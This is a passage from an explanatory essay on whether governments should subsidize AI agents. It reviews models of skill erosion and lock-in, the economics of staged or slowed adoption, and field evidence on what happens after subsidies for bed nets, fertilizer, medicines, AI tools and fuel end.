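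As in the worked example of Arthur's model, a slightly longer subsidy can change the outcome completely. Here the effect lasts because people's skills eroded during the subsidy. Once the subsidy ends and the price returns to its old level, AI is again worth less than expert work, but by then too few people can do expert work.

The boost has to last longer if skill erodes slowly:

| Rate at which AI users lose skill, per time unit | Length of boost that locks in half the runs |
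|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 11 |

The figures level off at about 9, probably because AI use needs time to spread from its first few users, however quickly they forget. Fewer random choices also slow the spread, so the critical duration rises to about 24 when people choose at random in 0.5 percent of decisions instead of 2 percent.

"Locked in" here means that more than half the population still uses AI 400 time units after the boost. Given enough time, the simulated population would escape by chance.

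To get people to work without AI again through price alone, a government would have to make AI less attractive than it was before the subsidy. When *b* changes very slowly, adoption rises past one half at *b* = 0.86 and falls back below it at *b* = 0.45. When *b* changes about thirty times faster, these values are 1.11 and 0.19, because people take time to respond.

The subsidy makes a lasting difference only if *b* at full price lies inside the bistable range. If *b* is above that range, people would adopt AI without a subsidy, though perhaps later, and if it is below, they go back to unaided work when the subsidy ends. Because AI tools are improving, *b* could rise past the upper threshold while a subsidy is running, in which case the subsidy would have done little to cause the resulting dependence.

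### Who still has the skill

A population's average skill is a poor guide to whether it can go back. Take 100 people, 70 of whom use AI, with *b* at 0.6. Sixty of the 100 are experts and the rest have no skill. If the experts are all 30 non-users and 30 of the AI users, the population returns to unaided work. If they are 9 of the non-users and 51 of the AI users, everyone ends up using AI. (These numbers apply the dividing line that Lambiotte found in simulations.)

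Skill held by a non-user contributes about three times as much to a return to working without AI as the same skill held by an AI user. Peers can see what a skilled non-user earns, whereas an AI user earns *b* regardless of skill and loses skill until they switch back. The faster skill erodes, the less an AI user's expertise contributes to a return.

Skill erosion strengthens the case for the offices that never adopt agents. Ten experienced caseworkers who still decide claims would help more with a return to working without agents than ten equally experienced colleagues who now supervise them. A government that only counts qualified staff could miss this difference.

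### What keeps people from going back

The population in this model stays dependent on AI mainly because people are impatient. At *b* = 0.6, someone with no skill who stops using AI would be earning more than an AI user after 4.6 time units and would have made up the early losses after about 11. But roughly three-quarters of holdouts return to AI within two units, because they compare current payoffs and don't consider what practice would bring. People who planned ahead might well go back to working without it, and Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions among the extensions still to be made.

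A government could also order everyone to stop using AI at once. Nobody could then give up, and the whole population would pass the old payoff of 0.6 after the same 4.6 units. So the model gives a reason why people would not return voluntarily to working without AI after a subsidy, but much less reason why a government could not make them. The model assumes that everyone remains available to relearn the work. An order would be hardest for the benefits office because it has let most of its caseworkers go.

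The width of the bistable range also depends on the assumption that novices and experts benefit equally from AI. If skill also improves AI-assisted work, people lose part of their reason to rely on AI as their skill fades. In one set of calculations, the range was 0.24 wide when skill added nothing to AI users' payoff, 0.14 when each unit of skill added 0.2, and 0.05 when each unit added 0.4.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data. The model still has two thresholds under several changes to the imitation rule, but the values 0.32 and 1, and the jump between 15 and 17 time units, depend on the chosen parameters. A government can't use them to work out how many months of free AI are safe.

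### When crowding cancels the effect

AI-assisted work may lose value as more people produce it, because the results resemble one another. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes both this crowding effect and skill erosion in a closely related model. As adoption grows, erosion makes unaided work less attractive, but crowding also makes working with AI less attractive. If crowding is strong enough, the population settles at a mix of AI-assisted and unaided work, and there is no lock-in.

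With expert work worth 1, two stable states can exist only if

(1 − *h*) / (1 + *r*) − *c* > 8*m*.

Here *h* is the skill that remains after long reliance on AI, *c* is the strength of crowding, and *m* is the rate at which people switch for no particular reason. The ratio *r* compares how long people stay with one way of working with how long their skills take to adjust. If *h* = 0, *r* = 1, *c* = 0.25 and *m* = 0.002, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.016, so lock-in is possible. If crowding doubles to 0.5, the left side drops to zero and lock-in disappears. Lock-in also disappears if crowding stays at 0.25 but AI users keep half of their skill.

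The ratio *r* matters because each person has their own skill level. When Frigerio and colleagues gave everyone the population's average skill, the bistable range ran from *b* = 0.33 to 0.92, but it shrank to 0.79 to 0.96 when they tracked each person's skill with *r* at about 1. People who currently work without AI have been practicing, so they are more skilled than average and make working without it more attractive to others. Models that use only average skill therefore tend to overestimate lock-in.

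The skill-decay studies that Frigerio and colleagues cite imply that unused cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months. If an office's staff keep to one way of working for about two years and their skills have a half-life of two months, *r* is about 8, well above the value of 2.8 at which lock-in vanished in these simulations. When commitments are long, people who return to unaided work have time to relearn it, but the workforce becomes divided, with some people highly skilled and others almost helpless without AI.

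Crowding may do little to protect public services. An advertising agency's slogans lose value when they sound like everyone else's, but a correct benefits decision is no worse for resembling many others. More varied AI output is better for users but makes widespread adoption harder to reverse. When Frigerio and colleagues reduced crowding from 0.25 to 0.10, the threshold for adoption hardly moved, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the threshold for return fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

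### A critical level of AI capability

The most alarming conclusion comes from *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), which argues that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85 percent of full human competence, and that the loss is close to irreversible. In the model, people delegate a larger share of their tasks when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. Their capability grows with practice and decays with delegation.

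The 85 percent figure comes from a simulation in which Park and colleagues modeled 100 people for 200 steps at each of 50 levels of AI capability. They defined the threshold as the level at which average skill fell most steeply. Skill stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. The researchers chose the baseline learning rate, forgetting rate and strength of social pressure themselves, and other choices moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92. The simulated people also began with an average skill of 0.8, which probably affects the level at which AI starts to look better than they are. In the underlying equations, full independence becomes unstable only when AI capability reaches 1, much as Lambiotte's experts switch only when *b* passes 1. Random fluctuations in the simulation cause people to become dependent at lower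 levels of AI capability.

Park and colleagues calibrated other parts of the model to real data. For each of four fields, including medicine and aviation, they took one measured decline in performance and computed the forgetting rate that would produce it. Fitting one adjustable number to one observation always gives a perfect fit, and they acknowledge that this leaves no data for testing the model. They also fitted 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is good, but many things changed in schools over those two decades, and a gradual decline in scores is not evidence of a sudden collapse at 85 percent. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis".

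The claim of irreversibility depends on an assumption about learning. In Lambiotte's model a person with no skill learns fastest. Here learning requires existing skill, so someone near zero hardly improves at all. With AI removed and the baseline values, skill grows at each step by

0.05 × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill).

In Park and colleagues' model, growth speeds up as skill returns, and solving their equation gives about 92 steps to climb from zero to half of full capability. Their own sensitivity analysis reports a recovery time of 78. With the same baseline values, complete delegation takes 100 steps to reduce skill from 1 to 0.05, so recovery takes roughly as long as the loss did. The model therefore does not support their statements that the climb would take about 2,000 steps and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Recovery could still be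 slow, especially if the teachers have gone too.

The simulations of regular practice are more useful for anyone who wants to be able to withdraw AI later. At an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40 percent raised it to 0.53. Random outages had a similar effect. The size of these gains depends on the chosen parameters, but any model in which practice maintains skill would show a gain.

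### Adopting AI with full knowledge of the cost

People in the models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues never look ahead. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) instead models a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI use will erode a worker's skill and chooses how much AI use to allow. Even so, the worker can end up producing less than before using AI.

In the simplest version, AI adds the same amount for skilled and unskilled workers. If *u* is the share of work done with AI and *a* is AI's own contribution, output is

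skill + *a* × *u* − *u*².

The last term reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill drifts toward 1 − *u*. Suppose *a* = 1, skill adjusts at 30 percent a year and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The best choice is then *u* = 0.125. Output first rises from 1 to 1.11, then falls to 0.98 as skill fades to 0.875. The decision-maker accepts the permanent 2 percent loss because the gains come first. At these rates, adoption is worthwhile when *a* exceeds 0.75, but long-run output exceeds its original level only when *a* is above 1.25.

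Caosun and Aral reserve the name "augmentation trap" for the worse case in which the worker would have been better off over a whole career if nobody had adopted AI. Workers who choose for themselves never fall into it, since they can decline to use AI, but it can arise when someone else decides for them. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26 percent, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. A minister with an election in two years has a similar incentive to favor heavy use, and a subsidy that covers the early bills strengthens that incentive.

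In Caosun and Aral's model, a temporary subsidy can permanently lower skill if AI mostly replaces expertise, but not if AI makes expertise more valuable. When AI makes expertise more valuable, all workers move toward the same skill level wherever they start, so skill would fall during a period of cheap AI and recover afterwards. When AI mostly replaces expertise, there can be two stable outcomes. In one example, where full skill is 5, workers who start above 1.67 develop fully and those who start below it lose all their skill. A subsidy that pushed a trainee below that threshold would have a permanent effect. The model assumes that using AI never builds skill, so it excludes tools that teach and new abilities such as supervising agents.

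At the assumed rate, skill recovers with a half-life of about 2.3 years once AI use stops. In Lambiotte's model, the half-life is three and a half weeks if one time unit is a week. To match 2.3 years, a time unit would have to last eight months, which would mean that people reconsider their use of AI only once every eight months. The boost would then have to last about eleven years to cause lock-in, instead of four months. Neither choice of time unit is based on measurements of skill, but the choice determines whether a government planning a two-year subsidy should be advised to expect lock-in.

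### When users stop checking

Relying on AI can also lead people to check its work less. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would gain from cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two offices use each other's decisions. If both check what their agents produce, each gains 3. If only one checks, it gains 0, while the other gains 4 because it saves time and still receives reliable decisions. If neither checks, each gains 1. Each office gains more by skipping the checks, whatever the other does, so both skip them and end up with 1.

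The paper calls the result "delegation lock-in". Careful users stop checking the AI's work because they can't match the output of those who don't check. The paper models this by changing Arthur's equation so that the quality of AI-assisted work eventually falls as adoption spreads, because errors accumulate and fewer people can spot them. People keep delegating anyway because it saves effort and everyone else works that way.

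This is a sketch, with no simulation or data. The dilemma follows from the order of the payoffs, which the paper assumes. The paper also describes a stable mixture in which a minority of users keeps checking, and predicts that audits and disclosure rules will change the payoffs. The way out differs from the one in the skill models because users can start checking again without giving up AI, but they need enough skill to recognize a mistake. An office whose staff have lost that skill may not discover a serious flaw in its agents until it has harmed applicants.

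## Models of how fast to adopt when harms may appear later

A government that gives away AI agents has to decide how widely to spread them before it knows what harm they may do. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the automobile. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that everyone can see today, when change is hard.

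Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition: a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if it does only small damage that they can soon undo. Genus and Stirling add some of his less familiar advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For the benefits offices, that would favor letting each office choose its own system over building one national platform.

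Croy objects that keeping mistakes correctable costs money, and that Collingridge doesn't say how to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out the value of monitoring the air for car exhaust. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted, and judging that in advance takes some of the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Croy settles for the weaker rule that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. A government could follow it by subsidizing agents in most offices and paying the rest to continue without them.

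### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists had found a way to value flexibility a few years before Collingridge wrote. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the development could not be undone and the value of preserving the land was uncertain. Preserving the land leaves the option to develop it later, after learning more, and this gives preservation an extra value, now usually called option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The same logic explains why Dixit's investors hesitate.

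Suppose that wide use of agents is worth 10 to a country in each of two periods. There is a 30 percent chance that a flaw appears at the start of the second period, and continued use is then worth −50. Giving up the agents costs *C*. (These numbers are invented too.) If *C* is below 50, the country gives up flawed agents, so adopting now is worth

10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × *C*.

If *C* is above 50, it is cheaper to live with the flaw, and the last term becomes 0.3 × 50.

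The country could instead wait for one period. If laboratory tests would reveal any flaw in that time, it adopts only sound agents, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If a flaw shows up only in use, the country learns nothing by waiting, and adopting in the second period would be worth 7 − 15 = −8, so it never adopts. It could also run a pilot in a tenth of uses, with a tenth of the benefit, harm and exit cost, and expand only if no flaw appears.

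| Exit cost *C* | Adopt everywhere now | Pilot that reveals the flaw | Wait, tests find the flaw | Wait, only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.5 | 7.85 | 7 | 0 |
| 45 | 3.5 | 6.65 | 7 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 6.5 | 7 | 0 |

When the exit cost is low, the country should adopt everywhere at once, and a universal subsidy does no harm by encouraging that. Above an exit cost of about 33, the country does better to run a pilot, or to wait if tests can find the flaw. At an exit cost of 80, the flawed agents stay in use, as critics of subsidies fear. Even then, adopting now is worth 2, which is more than never adopting, so a government could reasonably adopt a technology that it knows it will not withdraw. But a pilot would be worth 6.5, so it would be a mistake to adopt now instead of running one.

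The example also illustrates Croy's objection. With a 30 percent chance of a flaw, cutting the exit cost from 45 to 5 raises the value of adopting now by 12, so a government should be willing to spend up to 12 on that reduction, perhaps by keeping trained staff. If the chance is 1 percent, the same reduction is worth only 0.4. A rough estimate of the risk is enough to tell these cases apart, but a government with no estimate can't set a budget for reducing the exit cost.

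Pilots and tests can also miss the flaw. With an exit cost of 45, a pilot or test has to catch it about 77 percent of the time to beat adopting everywhere now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that case can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### The case for going slowly

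*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known model of this choice for AI. In the model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A "disaster" occurs if the new one turns out to have many harmful uses. Every sector using it would then switch back if it could, but some never can. The damage grows with the technology's capability. People learn about the risk only from the passage of time, so each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors are using the technology.

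A sector should adopt when

this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that a disaster ever happens, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50 percent chance of then being stuck with the new technology. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start equally good, and the new one improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster.

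After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 13 percent more than the old one, and the chance of a disaster in the coming year has fallen to about 0.4 percent. A sector that adopts gains the equivalent of 0.13 years of the old technology's output. In the same units, the expected loss is about 0.11 in the least dangerous sector, which should adopt, and 0.78 in the most dangerous one, which should wait. In the model, no sector adopts for the first 18 years. Adoption then speeds up, reaching 3 percent of sectors after 20 years, 29 percent after 30 and 78 percent after 40.

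Faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. If the growth advantage is 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.6, it is optimal for only about 30 percent of sectors to have adopted the technology after 40 years. Faster growth makes the eventual damage larger, and a few years' delay matters relatively little when the future will be so much richer. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

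These time scales depend heavily on how likely sectors are to get stuck and for how long. If the chance of being stuck were one in twenty instead of one in two, full adoption would come after about 15 years instead of more than 40. If half the sectors still got stuck but could get out after two years, it would come after little more than six. The hypothetical benefits office needed about two and a half years to hire caseworkers and clear its queue, a delay that harms applicants but is far from permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the chance of being stuck as given, so their model can't show how a government might lower it. Their example of irreversible adoption is ChatGPT in secondary schools, which they think may be impossible to roll back even if it proves to harm learning.

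Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The remedy is a tax on use, set separately for each sector. In one illustration, damage is expressed as a multiple of output, and a firm bears only the square root of that multiple. The initial tax would then be about 21 percent of output where damages are twice output, and 99 percent where they are five times output. A universal subsidy would instead encourage adoption, and would do so equally in dangerous and safe sectors.

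A single tax rate for all sectors slows adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. To change the order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date. A staged subsidy could follow the same order, paying for agents that draft letters years before it pays for agents that decide claims. Nothing in the model justifies subsidizing either kind of agent, though it leaves out the usual reasons for subsidies, such as helping people who can't afford the service.

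To use these results, a regulator has to know roughly how large the damage would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that Acemoglu and Lensman's framework doesn't cover how to estimate it, and considers a regulator who greatly overestimates the danger. In this model, that regulator would delay adoption needlessly for decades.

### The case for finding out by using it

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on how people learn in their model. People in the model find out about the danger without using the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Laboratories can test a drug or a building material, but they are much worse at predicting how millions of people will change their behavior. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first but have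 wider effects once everyone uses it.

Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible uses in which AI is adopted in the first period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use brings a benefit of 10 per period and has a 26 percent chance of also doing damage of 40. A single period of full use then loses 0.4 on average. If adoption is reversible, the government should still adopt AI everywhere, because it learns whether AI is harmful and can withdraw it if so. There is a 74 percent chance that AI is harmless and brings a benefit of 10 in the second period, so the expected total over both periods is 7.

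If adoption can't be reversed, adopting everywhere loses 0.4 twice, because the government can't withdraw AI even after learning that it is harmful. The government does best by starting with about 47 percent of uses and expanding if no harm appears, which is worth 1.4. Starting with a tenth is worth only 0.3, because such a small trial reveals very little. So irreversibility is a reason to adopt in stages in Gans's model too, but the first stage should be much larger than what most people would call a pilot. A government optimistic enough to adopt AI everywhere if it had no chance to learn has reason to hold back a little when it can learn.

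This is the best theoretical case for a universal subsidy, and it would change the earlier table substantially. With an exit cost of 45, a pilot in a tenth of uses was worth 6.65, assuming it always revealed the flaw. If the pilot has only a one in ten chance of revealing the flaw, it is worth about 0.2, less than the 3.5 from adopting everywhere.

Whether the chance of discovering a flaw grows in proportion to use depends on the flaw. A pilot that handles 100 applications a day will handle 25,000 in a year of 250 working days. An error that affects one application in 8,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in that year, so expanding the pilot tenfold would add little except for very rare errors. Other harms appear only when nearly everyone has adopted. If a tenth of offices use agents, colleges still train caseworkers and the old software still has enough customers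 to stay on the market. A government would therefore learn almost nothing from a pilot about how hard it would be to stop using agents after ten years of universal use.

Wide use reveals harm only if somebody is looking for it. When every office gets agents on the same day, nobody can compare offices that have them with offices that don't. If rejected claims rise that year, the cause could be the agents, a change in the rules or a recession. Giving agents to randomly chosen offices first would show the cause more clearly and expose fewer people to any flaw. Gans's formula includes only how much AI is in use, so it leaves out this advantage of a staged subsidy.

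Gans treats adoption as either reversible or not, whereas in the skill-erosion models it becomes less reversible the longer it lasts. That suggests a compromise: a government could subsidize agents widely for a short, fixed period and review the results while people can still do the work themselves. But if most of the exit cost comes from replacing dismissed staff, even a short universal program could be expensive to undo unless offices agree to keep their caseworkers until it ends.

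In an article for Business & Finance, Gans accepts that a pause may be advisable, so long as the fears behind it rest on more than speculation. He also wants governments to fund research on AI architectures that the market neglects, so that an alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful. An alternative would help with any flaw that all the leading models share.

### Newer models, and the case for stages

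A firm can learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. The firm decides how far to scale up and can never scale back. It may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less about harm or gains more from success than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much use may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how far it would go itself, given what is publicly known, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may go more slowly. When even an overly keen firm holds back, it probably has a good reason, and society gains from its caution. They prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology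 Regulation* (2024), proposes a related policy for risky research, a fixed tax with a hard quota on experiments.

A speed limit for agents might allow 50 offices to adopt them this quarter and another 50 next quarter if no serious problem has appeared. This is the closest any of these models comes to a staged subsidy. But the model never lets use shrink, so discovering a serious problem only stops further adoption, and the first 50 offices keep their flawed agents. A government that stages only its subsidy has even less control, because offices can still buy agents at full price.

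*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), by Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, considers a single firm's choice between deploying AI fully, running a limited pilot and waiting. If the firm would learn enough about its own operations from a pilot, it should start one early and delay full deployment. Rapid progress in AI can strengthen the case for doing both. Starting small can be the best policy even though the paper considers only the adopting firm's returns and leaves out harm to outsiders.

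Slow adoption can also be better when the AI has no safety flaw. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models workers who lose routine jobs and queue for a limited number of retraining places. If adoption is fast, the queue gets too long and some workers leave the labor force for good. The best speed is therefore slower than the market's, and it rises if the government expands retraining. Fast adoption would also make it harder to go back to working without AI, because caseworkers who have retired or given up looking for work are hard to rehire.

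Going slowly helps with safety only if someone uses the time to study or reduce the risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) makes this point about frontier models. In its scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and finish development within 30 months. The most advanced model's risk is 57 times the cap, and halving it takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety research, so getting below the cap takes at least 17 months. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, it takes 34 months, and the regulator can't meet both limits. The same applies to subsidies. A government that spreads its program over five years but tests nothing between stages gives up benefits and learns only what it happens to notice.

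Staged adoption also works only if the government will stop when the evidence is bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator that cares only about society's welfare never has a reason to abandon their speed limit halfway. Their proof doesn't cover a minister who would lose votes by denying the next 50 offices what the first 50 got for free.

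## What people and governments do when a subsidy ends

In the skill-erosion models, making a subsidy slightly longer can determine whether people keep using AI at full price. Economists have tested what people do after a subsidy ends, mostly with bed nets, fertilizer and medicines. They offer a discount to households chosen by lottery, end it, and later check who buys at the ordinary price. Because the households are chosen at random, a clear difference in later purchases between those offered the discount and the rest is probably due to the discount.

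### Bed nets in Kenya

*Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) describes an experiment that offered an improved antimalarial bed net to 1,120 households in rural western Kenya. The price varied at random from nothing to $3.80, about two days' pay for casual farm work. Almost everyone took the net when it was free, but only 7 percent bought it at $3.80.

A year later, Dupas offered another net to every household in four of the six areas, this time at the same price of $2.30. About 14 percent of households first offered a net for more than 75 cents bought this one. Those first offered a net for 75 cents or less were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy. That gain is only marginally significant, but the data rule out a drop of more than a few points. The subsidized households also had less need for a net, because most already owned one of this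 type, which lasts four or five years, while most of the others had none.

The subsidy could have raised later demand by letting people try the net, which 90 percent of buyers thought was better than their earlier nets. It could also have lowered demand by making the low price seem normal, an effect called price anchoring. Dupas fitted a model to separate the two effects and estimated that experience with the net raised demand as much as a 30 percent price cut would have, while anchoring had almost no effect. The estimate for experience assumes that a second net is worth 85 percent of the first, and it would be much smaller if both were worth the same. Anchoring may have been weaker because the vouchers showed the full retail price, which people don't see when they get a free service with no price attached.

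In the first months, a household was also 22 percentage points more likely to buy a net if all its neighbors in the study had a large discount than if none did. A year later the effect seemed to have reversed, though the estimate is imprecise. Dupas suggests that the many nets nearby had made malaria rarer, so people had less reason to buy one.

### Fertilizer in Mozambique

*Subsidies and the African Green Revolution* (Carter, Laajaj and Yang, 2021) studied 514 maize farmers who had entered a lottery for a government voucher. The voucher took 73 percent off a $117 package of fertilizer and improved seed, and was valid for one planting season. The researchers followed the farmers for two more seasons after it expired.

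Only 41 percent of the farmers who won vouchers used them, mostly because the rest couldn't pay their share. Even so, winning a voucher clearly raised fertilizer use in the subsidized season. In the next two seasons, the effect was about 40 percent as large on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. The effect on improved seed nearly disappeared. Most of the farmers had not used fertilizer in the ten years before the study, whereas improved seed was already familiar, so they had more to learn about fertilizer.

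Farmers also learned from one another, but with a delay. Those who discussed farming with at least two lottery winners apparently waited to see the harvest. Their fertilizer use showed no clear change in the subsidized season, but afterwards it rose by about as much as the voucher had raised the winners' use during the subsidy. This was true even of farmers who had lost the lottery. Carter and colleagues estimate that 70 percent of the program's benefits came through such contacts and that 74 percent came after the subsidy ended.

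The farmers who lost the lottery are useful evidence about lock-in. Most of them had received no subsidized fertilizer, and they hadn't reorganized their farms around it, so the difficulty of switching back can't explain why they started buying it. They bought it because they now expected it to raise their yields. However, officials had judged the farmers in the sample to be interested in modern methods, and other farmers might have learned less.

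### When free supply reduced later purchases

In northern Uganda, free supply had the opposite effect. For *Short-term Subsidies and Seller Type* (2019), Fischer, Karlan and colleagues sent marketers door to door in 120 villages with a painkiller, a deworming drug and a treatment for childhood diarrhea. The products were free in half the villages and for sale in the rest. About ten weeks later, a different company came to sell the same products.

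| Product | Change in later purchases after free supply, compared with sale |
|---|---|
| Painkiller | −9 percentage points |
| Deworming drug | −12 percentage points |
| Diarrhea treatment | −5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

The painkiller is the best test of price anchoring because nearly everyone already knew what it did. Leftover tablets don't explain the drop, since households in the free villages had no more of them than those in the other villages. Among people who declined to buy, 10 percent in the free villages said that they or someone they knew had got the product free before, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. Households in the free villages were also 13 percentage points more likely to expect free supplies in future.

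One weakness of this evidence is that the marketers tried only once to find each household and missed many of them. If all the missed households count as not buying, only the result for the three products together remains significant. Fischer and colleagues also had no record of what people bought in shops.

A free trial can also reduce later use simply because people don't like the product. When a school program in Kenya introduced a small fee for deworming pills that had been free, coverage fell from 75 to 19 percent. Dupas suspects that families had learned from the free pills that the nausea outweighed the benefit to their own children. Offices that expect too much of AI agents could likewise drop them after a free trial.

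### Free AI, and what people did next

The nearest AI equivalent of these trials gave researchers a free sample. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, took about 31,000 papers that researchers had posted online in the first half of 2024. For a randomly chosen half of the papers, they sent the researchers one email with a link to AI-generated feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. They then ran an AI detector on the abstracts of papers that the researchers posted over the following year.

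Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, the detector attributed 15.0 percent of later text to AI for those sent feedback and 14.2 percent for those not sent it, a relative increase of about 5 percent. The effect was probably larger for those who read the feedback, because this figure includes authors who never opened the email. The increase was about 8 percent for authors based outside English-speaking countries, while the effect on the others was too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern would fit learning, because people who write in a second language have more to gain from the help.

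The comparison group reached 14.2 percent without the free feedback, although some of that figure will be detector error. The feedback therefore accounts for only about a twentieth of the AI text in the treated authors' abstracts. Most of them would have come to use AI anyway, in which case a subsidy changes little in the long run. But a single email is a very small push compared with years of free agents. Both groups could also use free chatbots throughout the year, so Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone would start paying.

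In two randomized trials with 310 participants, Edelman, Ngwe and Peng's *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity* found that people who had tried an AI tool for office tasks said they were willing to pay more for it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 paying ChatGPT customers how they would respond to a 25 percent price rise. Thirty said they would keep their plan. The other 39, more than half, said they would leave it: 15 for a cheaper plan, 14 for a competitor and 10 to stop using AI tools. The question was hypothetical, and the end of a full subsidy would be a much bigger change than a 25 percent price rise.

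A free AI tool may attract few users. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a Chinese medical-device company, only 15 percent of the roughly 5,000 office, sales and technical staff tried its AI assistant in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit 200 queries a month and threatened to fine people who repeatedly fell short. Many more employees started using the assistant, but 31 percent of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

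Three months later, headquarters halved the requirement, and branches made the change at different times. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that had not, and estimate that the lower target cut queries by 30 percent. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the decline, and useful queries hardly changed. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. The company had not assigned branches at random, and it lowered the target rather than removing it. But anyone who had judged the company's dependence on AI by the number of queries would have greatly overestimated it. A government that counts log-ins to its free agents could make the same mistake, especially if it also sets usage targets for its offices.

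### Subsidies that were meant to be temporary

These subsidies ended, so the researchers could study what happened afterward. Subsidies end less often outside experiments. Carter and colleagues point out that ten African countries introduced farm subsidies like Mozambique's after 2003. Experts had advised making such programs temporary, but in all ten countries they became permanent. Together they cost nearly $1 billion a year and take up 20 to 25 percent of these countries' public spending on agriculture.

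In an influential 1993 paper, *When Effect Becomes Cause*, the political scientist Paul Pierson explained this kind of persistence by arguing that a policy changes the politics that produced it. People who receive a benefit make plans that depend on it and have a reason to organize to defend it. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson used this argument to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programs much less than they had hoped. The people who lose from a cut know who they are and feel the loss at once, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers.

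Thatcher succeeded in cutting a state pension linked to earnings. It dated only from 1978 and had paid out very little, so few people depended on it yet. Social Security in the United States had been paying pensions for decades and was much better defended. By this reasoning, a government would find it easier to end an AI subsidy after two years than after ten. Its defenders could include the companies that supply the agents and offices that have already spent what they saved by employing fewer caseworkers. If free supply makes people less willing to pay, as it seems to have done in Uganda, it also gives them more reason to demand that the subsidy continue.

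### Fuel prices in Nigeria and Iran

Nigeria's government ended its gasoline subsidy on January 1, 2012, and the price rose overnight from 65 naira a liter to about 140. Large protests followed, and a general strike began on January 9. A week later President Goodluck Jonathan lowered the price to 97 naira, and the unions suspended the strike. Ten years later, the subsidy was still costing the government billions of dollars a year.

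Iran had raised fuel prices even more steeply in December 2010. Gasoline went from 1,000 rials a liter to 4,000 within a monthly ration and 7,000 beyond it. But the government had deposited money in households' bank accounts beforehand, and it let them withdraw it when prices went up. The payments came to about $45 per person per month, regardless of how much fuel people used, so a poor family without a car could gain more from the payments than it lost to higher prices. Iran had no protests on the scale of Nigeria's. Nigeria's government had promised to spend the savings on public works and services, but many people did not believe it.

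The cash probably helped, but it was not the only difference. Iran's government had spent much longer preparing for the change, and it had violently suppressed mass protests the year before, which would have discouraged new ones. The payments also created a group of people who wanted to keep them. In 2014 the government asked people who didn't need the money to give it up, and more than 90 percent of the population signed up to keep receiving it.

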